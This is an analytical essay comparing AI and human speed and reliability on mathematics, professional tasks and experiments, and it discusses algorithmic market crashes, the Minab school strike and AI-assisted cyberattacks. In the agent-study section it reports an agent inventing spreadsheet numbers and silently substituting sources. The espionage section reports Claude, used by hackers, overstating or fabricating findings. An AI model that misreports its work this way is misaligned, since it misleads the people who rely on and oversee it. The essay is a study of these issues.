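AI companies have good reason to announce the problems their systems solve but little reason to announce failed attempts. A reader who sees 372 successes can't tell whether the system tried 400 problems or 40,000. Aaronson was surprised that his own conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release and assumed that the company had tried it. If he was right, OpenAI failed a few weeks before PSI succeeded and never announced it.

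An AI's failure to solve a mathematical problem can go out of date very quickly. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a staff member asking Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude didn't prove it, but raised the proportion of the relevant points known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic said it didn't expect those techniques to lead to a full proof. Three months later, Alpöge and Claude had one.

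Yudkowsky argues that solving the Riemann hypothesis also weakens the suspicion that AI systems succeed only on famous problems that happen to suit them, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. This is a good argument about that problem, but it doesn't show how often AI systems succeed on others. Forecasters also did badly. Williams notes that a group with strong records had given only a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem (the set of seven that includes the Riemann hypothesis) would be solved by the end of the year.

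Open problems are also a lopsided test, because they are all questions people have failed to answer. A system could be worse than mathematicians at most of their work and still solve some of them. A fair comparison would give both the same new problems and count each side's failures. The number and importance of the 2026 results make it hard to believe that the systems were just lucky, but those results don't measure how much better than people the systems are, or at which parts of mathematicians' work.

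Proving theorems is only one part of mathematics. People chose nearly all of the famous problems, decided why they mattered and stated them so exactly that a computer could recognise a solution. Someone planning a hospital or negotiating a treaty can't write down the goal that precisely. A failed proof also uses little more than computing time, so a system can fail thousands of times in private before it succeeds. When an agent sends an email or moves money, even its failed attempts have effects in the outside world.

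## Timed comparisons on professional work

The 2026 proofs are weak evidence about relative speed, because mathematicians and AI systems didn't start on the same problems at the same time. In programming, office work and machine-learning research, several groups have given people and AI agents the same tasks and recorded the quality of the work and the time or computing it took.

### How METR measures the length of a task

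METR's time horizons are the best-known results of this kind. To measure a task's length, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish the task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that a single very slow attempt doesn't distort much. For a minority of tasks, METR relies on expert estimates or other timings instead.

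Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p, which is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), the formula in METR (2026), a note on how modelling choices affect the estimates. If β is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 73 seconds. (METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks.)

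This calculation leaves out the agent's own running time. METR doesn't publish exact running times, because they depend on which company runs the model and on the software around it. It says agents are faster mostly because they take fewer actions than people, since they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. They also type faster. But METR's statement that agents are typically several times faster applies only to tasks the agents complete. An employer who can't tell in advance which tasks an agent will fail also has to pay for the failed attempts.

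A horizon also doesn't show how much success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. METR also leaves out work that is easy to divide. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so the horizon doesn't cover the jobs where parallel copies help most.

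### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

If an agent completes nearly every task in a test, the results show that its horizon is long but not how long. For this reason, when METR added its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't give reliable estimates above 16 hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 update of the test, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The extra tasks narrowed the range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, but only to between about 3 and 12 hours. The range for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI, which quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

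The rate of growth also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2023, horizons have doubled every 165 days on the old set and every 131 days on the new one. Horizons grew quickly on both, so the growth is much better established than any particular rate.

### Whether the people were a strong baseline

People also failed some of METR's tasks, but the time horizon doesn't account for this, because it uses only successful human attempts and then requires the agent to succeed 50% of the time. A LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, proposes comparing agents with people's actual success rates. It fits the same kind of curve to people's results and finds the task length at which that curve crosses the agent's. On this measure, GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's participants on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, nearly twice its 50% horizon, though both failed more than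 half the time at that length.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the curves crossed at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The figure is absurd, and the post itself warns against taking it literally, but it's easy to see where it comes from. On a logarithmic scale, each curve becomes a straight line that starts at a level a and falls with a steepness b, and the lines cross where

log t = (a_model − a_people) / (b_model − b_people)

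When the two lines are almost equally steep, a tiny change in either one's steepness moves the crossing point enormously, because calculating that point involves dividing by the difference in steepness. If better-motivated people would succeed about twice as often on METR's longest tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure drops to 35.9 minutes.

The human baseline was probably weak. According to the post, METR has acknowledged that its participants didn't have strong incentives. METR also says that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because the participants were new to each project, like freshly hired staff. The post argues that a weak human baseline is still better than a 50% threshold with no known connection to what people can do. If the human curve is extended to month-long tasks, it predicts that people would succeed only about 3% of the time, so it makes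 little sense to require a 50% success rate from an AI before calling it human-level. One commenter found it hard to see what such a success rate would mean for a person with years to finish the job.

The post is right that a fair comparison has to count people's failures. But the answer is unreliable, because it can change from 845,000 years to 36 minutes depending on how hard the participants tried. METR's data are therefore better for comparing models with one another than for deciding whether models exceed people.

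### When the time limit decides the winner

In RE-Bench, a 2024 study of machine-learning research tasks, METR varied the time available. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents made quick progress at the start but gained less from extra time. Those agents are now badly out of date, but the result shows that a claim that one side is faster may hold only for some deadlines.

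METR (2026) has since proposed measuring the crossing point directly, in money instead of time. Its *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. METR illustrated the idea with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

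A short deadline can also make people look worse than they are. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriWeb*, built a set of 302 research tasks that require collecting many facts from different websites. The people who wrote the reference answers typically spent one to two hours on each. The researchers then had five other people attempt 50 of the tasks with 12 minutes for each, about as long as a typical "deep research" agent took. Nobody completed a single task. The table gives the average percentage of each answer that was correct:

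| | Time per task | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | At most 12 minutes | 47% | 40% | 15% | 6% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | About 12 minutes | 84% | 56% | 8% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with a search engine | About 4 minutes | 80% | 58% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| OpenAI o3, several agents together | About 40 minutes | 69% | 62% | 6% | 4% | 0% |

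These agents were well ahead of people on the two easier levels. However, Liu and colleagues had sorted the tasks into levels by how well agents did on them. Level 1 contained the tasks that at least one agent had completed, and level 5 contained the tasks on which no agent had made any progress. This sorting guaranteed much of the pattern in the agents' rows.

Liu and colleagues expect people to get close to 100% without the deadline. That isn't a measurement, since the answer key consists of people's own answers, but several reviewers had checked those answers. The best agent fully completed only about 10% of the whole set. People therefore did much better than these 2025 agents when they had an hour or two, but worse on the easier tasks when they had 12 minutes.

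### Fast work that isn't good enough

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded how people and agents did the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each task, and let them use any software they liked. The four agent set-ups were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands running on two different models.

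On tasks that both a person and an agent completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, or were about 8.5 times as fast. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's. The 8.5-fold figure therefore comes from the tasks that suited the agents best, and probably overstates their advantage on the others.

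Some of the failures would be hard for an employer to notice. One agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble reading the company reports it was given and searched the web for other reports to use instead. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage such behaviour if it rewards an agent for producing an output without checking how the agent produced it.

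The agents were fast partly because they wrote programs for nearly everything, even graphic design, where people used visual tools and could see what they were making. This approach works well for cleaning a large data set or coding a website, but there is no obvious way to design a logo with it.

About a quarter of the freelancers' recorded sessions involved AI tools. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none. People who handed over the whole job were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results, but this figure comes from only about three people, who chose to work this way and may have been less skilled. In one data analysis task, a person found the right files and the agent did the rest, which took 68.7% less time than a person working alone.

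Agents have become much more capable since then. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. On OSWorld, a popular set of such tasks, the human reference score is 72.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% on a representative subset, averaging 90 seconds per task.

Aggarwal and colleagues also found that an agent can finish sooner by thinking for longer. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task when set to think briefly and 268 seconds when set to think for longer, and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. With less thinking, it kept repeating actions that didn't work. Speeding up the computer's responses didn't reliably help either, because GPT-6 Astra sometimes received a screenshot before a window had opened and then had to wait and look again.

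Work that passes an automatic test may still be unacceptable to the person who has to use it. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that tests whether an agent's code fixes a given problem. About half of the recent agents' code changes that passed the tests were not good enough for the projects' maintainers to accept.

### The speed-up after review

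When OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, it said leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than industry experts. That figure covers only the time a model takes to produce its work, while the speed-up after review also includes time spent checking and redoing that work.

Let H be the time a person needs to do the task alone, m the model's time, r the review time and p the chance that the reviewer accepts the result. The model always runs and the reviewer always checks its work. With probability 1 − p, the reviewer rejects the work and a person does the whole task from the beginning. The average total is therefore m + r + (1 − p)H, and the speed-up is

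H / (m + r + (1 − p)H)

Suppose a task takes a person 400 minutes and the model 4, so the model by itself is 100 times faster. If review takes 60 minutes and a person has to redo the 40% of tasks where the reviewer rejects the result, the average total is 4 + 60 + 160 = 224 minutes, and the speed-up is about 1.8. An infinitely fast model would only reduce the total to 220 minutes. Raising the acceptance rate from 60% to 90% would increase the speed-up to 3.8.

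The formula assumes that rejected work is worthless. If a person could usually fix it in a quarter of the time it takes to start again, the speed-up in this example would also be 3.8. The formula can also overstate the speed-up, because it has no term for errors that the reviewer misses.

The appendix to *GDPval* contains the same calculation with measured values. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which, although they may sometimes have recognised a model by its style. A person needed 404 minutes for one of these tasks on average, by the experts' own account. An expert took 109 minutes to assess a model's work. GDPval treats the model's work as acceptable only if the expert preferred it to the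 professional's:

| Model | Preferred to the professional's work | Speed-up without review | Speed-up with one try | Speed-up with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o was the fastest model and the only one that would have made people slower, while GPT-5 was the slowest and saved the most time. In the last column, the person keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough. This takes 1/p attempts on average, so the speed-up is pH/(m + r). The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being good enough, although in practice a person would tell the model what was wrong and get quicker at reviewing.

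Trying a model once, and having a person do the task if the output isn't good enough, saves time on average only if p is greater than (m + r)/H. Here p is the probability that the output is good enough, m is the time the model takes, r is the time a person takes to review the output, and H is the time a person takes to do the task. With GDPval's figures for GPT-5, the threshold is about 28%. GPT-4o was well below it and o4-mini was barely above it.

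Beating an experienced professional is a high standard. When other experts re-examined a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29% of its results as bad or catastrophic and most of the rest as usable. If an employer accepted everything usable, p would rise to roughly 0.82 and GPT-5's speed-up with one try to about 2.2. The experts rated about 3% of these results as catastrophic, for instance because the model had insulted a customer or given a wrong diagnosis. The harm from a few such mistakes could outweigh all the time saved.

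Newer models do better than these, but as long as review takes 109 minutes, even a model that finished instantly and never had its work rejected would make the work only 3.7 times faster. A much larger speed-up would require people to check the work much faster, check only some of it, or not check it. GDPval doesn't count the time spent reviewing a human professional's work, which makes the models look somewhat worse than they should.

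The tasks also came with unusually complete instructions. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what the task required. In ordinary work, someone has to spend time finding that out and writing it down. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people or on unwritten knowledge, so its speed-ups may not apply to jobs that consist mostly of such tasks.

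### Choosing experiments

In machine-learning research, running an experiment can take much longer than deciding what to run. *TasteVal*, from October 2026, measures whether AI models choose experiments that make good use of that time. The model or human expert describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent carries it out, and the model or expert uses the results to plan the next one. Using the same agent throughout separates the quality of the decisions from skill at programming. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, within a total limit of 120 hours.

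The main measure compares how much chip time the model and the human experts need to reach the same score. If the best human attempt uses all 40 hours to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there were only eight tasks and results differed greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight, but leaving that task out of the whole comparison hardly changed the result.

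The comparison otherwise put the models at some disadvantage. It counted only the best expert attempt at each task but averaged each model's score over six runs. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, so a comparison at equal cost might have favoured the model more.

Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency, or how quickly they reach a given result, has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, after the full 40 hours, has doubled only about every 14.6 months, and that rate hasn't increased. The models have also become less likely to stall the way the agents in RE-Bench did. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their solution after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1.

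Fast writing may help a model here even though it doesn't shorten the experiments. The chip budget doesn't count time spent thinking, so a model can write hundreds of thousands of tokens while an experiment runs. When the researchers made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting, it began predicting experiments' results and deciding beforehand when it would abandon them. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the confidence interval includes zero, so this is only suggestive.

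The human experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Neither the experts' solutions nor the 540 model solutions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature.

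All eight tasks gave quick, accurate feedback on how well a solution was doing, which real research often lacks. On four of them, the researchers also tested the model without the scoring method, so it had to devise its own way to measure progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. However, the experts had access to the scores and would presumably also have done worse without them. With so few tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

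## Fast automated systems in markets and war

A professional who uses an AI model can usually check its work before anything depends on it. Trading software acts without that check, because an order that waited for a person's approval would arrive too late. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) reports that algorithms accounted for 92% of the volume on US stock markets by 2019. Most of these algorithms are narrow systems that follow fairly simple rules, and they were acting too fast for their supervisors to keep up long before language-model agents existed. Their failures therefore give some idea of what can go wrong when a system is fast but not very intelligent.

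### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down about 9% on the day. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated jointly. Their report that September, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), traced the crash to the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

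| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, which had bought some of these contracts, start selling too, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
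| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they try not to hold much for long. When too few outside buyers appeared, these firms traded the same contracts back and forth among themselves.

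This affected the selling program because its rule was to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If the traders' computers pushed the volume up to 50,000, it would sell 4,500, even though nobody new wanted to buy. The program finished selling in about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took price into account.

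This did not require any program to malfunction. The selling program followed its rule, and the high-frequency firms seem to have traded much as they had on the previous three days.

The seller, Waddell & Reed, denied that its trades had been disruptive. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, it pointed out that they made up only about 1% of the 5.7 million contracts traded that day. But a daily share doesn't show how concentrated the selling was, just as AlphaStar's average click rate didn't show its bursts of fast clicking. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, and at the worst moment all the offers to buy on the E-Mini market came to about $58 million. The company had a stronger argument that a sale of this size would normally have caused no trouble, since investors were already nervous about European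 debt and buyers had been withdrawing since the morning.

A separate crisis hit shares at about 2:45, when many trading firms' systems stopped trading, as they were set to do when prices moved strangely. With so few real offers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price.

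The two pauses had opposite effects. The exchange's pause in E-Mini trading stopped everyone at once, and buyers could return before any more contracts changed hands, but when individual firms stopped trading shares, the market stayed open without them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a faulty software update cost the brokerage Knight Capital more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

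Knight had a program that split customers' large orders into small ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function, unused since 2003, that kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused the switch that had turned on the old function, so on the eighth server, orders meant for the new code started the old function, which no longer stopped when a customer's order was complete.

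The program made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second, in response to 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

People could have prevented this without superhuman reactions. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed a huge position building up as soon as trading began. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders and didn't appear on the monitoring screen.

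Knight's technicians then tried to find the fault while the program kept trading. They guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old function on those servers as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the program from the market. Forty-five minutes was long enough to switch the program off, but the technicians tried to find the fault first and couldn't do so in that time.

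Finextra reports that a group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy and that the company later merged with another firm, Getco. The fault was trivial, and a second technician checking the installation could have caught it. The system's speed made the fault ruinous, since a clerk who misread 212 orders could hardly have made 4 million trades in one morning.

### Price jumps faster than a person can react

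The Flash Crash took minutes, but many smaller price jumps are over before a person could notice them. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012; published in revised form in 2013) searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% that took less than 1.5 seconds and included at least ten steps in the same direction. It found 18,520, more than ten per trading day.

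For comparison, Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. The sizes of jumps that lasted more than a second followed a power law, in which larger jumps are rarer by a steady proportion. The pattern broke down when they included jumps shorter than around 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 for rises. They concluded that below these durations people no longer take part and only machines trade.

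Their explanation is that fast traders crowd into the same few strategies. A program that must act in milliseconds has to be simple, so it can consider only a few recent price moves. In their model, traders who look at the last m moves have 2^(m+1) strategies to choose from. If m is 2, there are only eight strategies for 1,000 traders to share, so large groups buy or sell together by accident. When 10,000 traders act independently, buyers and sellers mostly cancel out and leave an imbalance of around 100, compared with 10,000 when they all make the same trade.

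The model is plausible, but the data don't show that this is what happened. Johnson and colleagues didn't know who had made each trade, and they said other explanations might fit. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) attributes the crashes to market rules instead. US rules protected only the best price on each exchange, so a trader could use a special type of order to also take the worse prices on one exchange, even if another exchange had better ones.

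*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of these events. That is hard to explain as a chain of programs reacting to one another. The paper also found that large orders were more common during the financial crisis, which would help explain why Johnson and colleagues saw so many of these jumps in bank shares.

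Henrichs and colleagues extended the work to 100 heavily traded stocks and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 492 happened on a single day in January, during a rush to buy certain popular shares. The gap between buying and selling prices usually widened just before a jump, and the biggest jumps came with the least trading. Most events happened shortly after the main session opened or closed, when there are few offers in the market and one order can move the price across the gaps between them. They think a shortage of offers explains these events better than fast reactions do, but they lacked the complete record of orders needed to settle the question.

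This is now the better-supported explanation, and it weakens the claim that the jumps show machines setting one another off. But a supervisor still can't stop a half-second jump partway through, whatever causes it. Few of these events do much damage, and about a quarter almost fully reverse with the next trade.

### How circuit breakers work

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-Mini trades, describes the current version of its short pause in *Velocity Logic*. For a few seconds, customers can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange doesn't match buyers with sellers. Trading then restarts from the orders that have built up.

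After the Flash Crash, regulators extended circuit breakers to individual shares. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* gives the first trigger as a price move of 10% or more within five minutes. A market-wide circuit breaker already existed in 2010, but the fall was too small to trigger it.

The best evidence that circuit breakers help is the E-Mini's recovery, which began within moments of the pause. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting traders supply the missing offers, and the regulators agree. CME Group was assessing its own product, though, and nobody can know what the price would have done without the pause. But the timing is striking, because the price had been falling faster and faster right up to the pause.

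Five seconds is also far too short for people to understand a market crash. The pause probably helped by stopping the programs from reacting to one another and letting orders collect, much less by giving people time to think. People controlled the outcome only by having chosen the rule years earlier.

Badly designed circuit breakers can do harm. In January 2016 China introduced one that closed its stock markets for the day after a fall of 7%. It did so on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and regulators withdrew it that week. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. Breakers also don't stop price moves smaller than their thresholds. A jump of 0.8% in a second is far below a 10% trigger, which is one reason such jumps were still common in 2014 and 2021.

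### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven combines intelligence from many sources, and US officials said it identified priority targets and helped choose weapons (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes staff planning strikes by clicking and dragging in one program, which cut hours or days of work to minutes.

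That morning, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Reports put the number killed at about 150 to 175, most of them children. An Associated Press (2026) reconstruction found that at least one of the missiles was American. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) suggests, based on commercial satellite images, that the school was hit in a precision strike on the military complex next door. The school building had once been part of that complex, and later images showed new walls and a separate entrance.

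There is wide agreement that the targeting information was out of date. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, says an analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019 in a note that the people choosing targets never saw. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) repeats a more serious allegation from CNN. CNN's three sources said the targeting platform carried warnings to re-check old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency".

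AI's role is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which looked like an ordinary human one. They also said that Anthropic's Claude, which worked with Maven to find points of interest, didn't directly create targets. By September, Bloomberg was reporting that Pentagon investigators saw overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside old intelligence, old images and staff cuts. Erfan's (2026) summary of the investigation, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, names only one of those four causes in its headline. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, was giving his opinion that a human made the final call, not evidence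 from the inquiry. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

The investigating officer's report might settle this, but the Pentagon had not published it by late November. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, the officer submitted a first version in April and the military command responsible for the region kept it. In *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Stewart and Ali (2026) describe a July demand for its release. No one has published how long a person spent reviewing the school as a target, or what that person saw.

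The number of targets struck in a day doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. A total of 1,000 targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but if 50 teams had shared the targets and worked around the clock, each target could have had 72 minutes of one team's attention. Much of the review could also have taken place earlier. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* reports that officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds of new locations to the lists in the final weeks. Some targets may therefore have had months of study and others almost none, a difference the average wouldn't show.

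More time might not have saved the school. A reviewer spending a whole day on the old images would still have seen a military building. They needed a recent photograph or the analyst's note. Speed could have contributed by discouraging people from looking for either. The reported warnings suggest that it did, but this remains an allegation from anonymous sources. Minab is therefore weaker evidence about speed than the Flash Crash or Knight Capital. It is better evidence that human approval doesn't protect people if the person approving relies on the same faulty information as the machine.

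### From flash crash to flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, fears that automated weapons could produce a *flash war*. He argues in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that armies, like traders, gain by reacting faster than their rivals, so each has a reason to take people out of the decision. Their systems could then set one another off and escalate a conflict before anyone could intervene. Battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock markets.

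Armies, like trading firms, face pressure to go faster. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Scharre, quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines made faster but bad decisions. Armies could also be surprised by how their systems interact, as trading firms can, because neither would share their software with rivals in advance.

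In other respects war is slower. Knight's program could make another trade in under a millisecond at almost no cost, while missiles are expensive, run out and take minutes or hours to arrive. Cyberattacks are much more like trading, so a flash war seems more likely to start with them than with tanks or ships. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* objects more broadly that common fears about military AI don't account for how forces use weapons, as one part of a longer process with other checks. That objection was reasonable in 2018, but it's less reassuring after a war in which, if CNN's sources are right, officials skipped some of those checks.

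Escalation might also be harder to stop in war than in a market. When a share price falls far too low, traders can profit by buying, which pushes the price back up. An attack creates no such opportunity and usually provokes another attack.

There has been no flash war so far, and Minab wasn't a small one, because no opposing system was driving events. In the nearest historical case, in 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. Defense One (2015) compares this with the Flash Crash and argues for keeping people in the decision as a "human circuit breaker". Petrov had only a few minutes, but he had good grounds for doubt because the system showed only a handful of missiles. Knight's staff had 45 minutes and made things worse. A person is a useful circuit breaker only with enough time,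 some independent way to judge, and permission to stop the system.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes an automatic version, which would restrict military AI systems once a conflict passed a set level of intensity. This would be harder to do in war than in a market, because an exchange can stop all its traders at once and no one has that power over two opposing armies. Each side would have to stop its own weapons and trust the other to do the same, and a side that stopped alone might lose. The rivals would need to agree on the rule in peacetime and have some way to check that it worked.

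A military circuit breaker has to work before launch because a missile strike can't be undone, whereas exchanges could cancel the worst trades of 6 May 2010 that same evening. At Minab, such a breaker might have been software that blocked a target until someone had checked it against a recent image. Traders could not bypass the E-Mini's five-second pause, but the platform had warnings that people could proceed past, if CNN's sources are right.

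## Incidents in which general AI agents acted before people noticed

A general agent whose first approach fails can try another, unlike Knight Capital's program, which could only repeat one mistake. Most evidence of general agents doing harm before anyone notices comes from incident reports, usually written by the company whose model caused the harm.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

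People picked the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. At those ratios, one person could have supervised roughly 20 to 30 such jobs at once.

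At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, at several per second, a rate that Anthropic calls physically impossible for people. That was the combined rate of groups of Claude instances that the hackers ran against several targets at the same time, and Anthropic doesn't say how many instances there were. The ordinary network scanners that the hackers also used can send far more requests per second. The rate is therefore good evidence that a machine was doing the work, but it doesn't show how much of the work needed AI.

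Ars Technica reported at the time that outside security researchers questioned the claim of 80% to 90%. Anthropic, the only company with the full records, estimated that figure from the pace, volume and pattern of the activity. It published no technical traces that other companies could check.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The hackers had to check everything it reported, as an employer has to review an agent's office work.

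The hackers kept control of Claude throughout, but Anthropic and the victims didn't know what was happening. Anthropic gives no start date, so it is unclear how long the campaign went unnoticed. Once Anthropic noticed, it spent ten days working out the campaign's full extent and banned accounts as it found them. The bans stopped Claude, but the hackers had apparently already passed some of their access to other teams.

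### The break-in at Hugging Face

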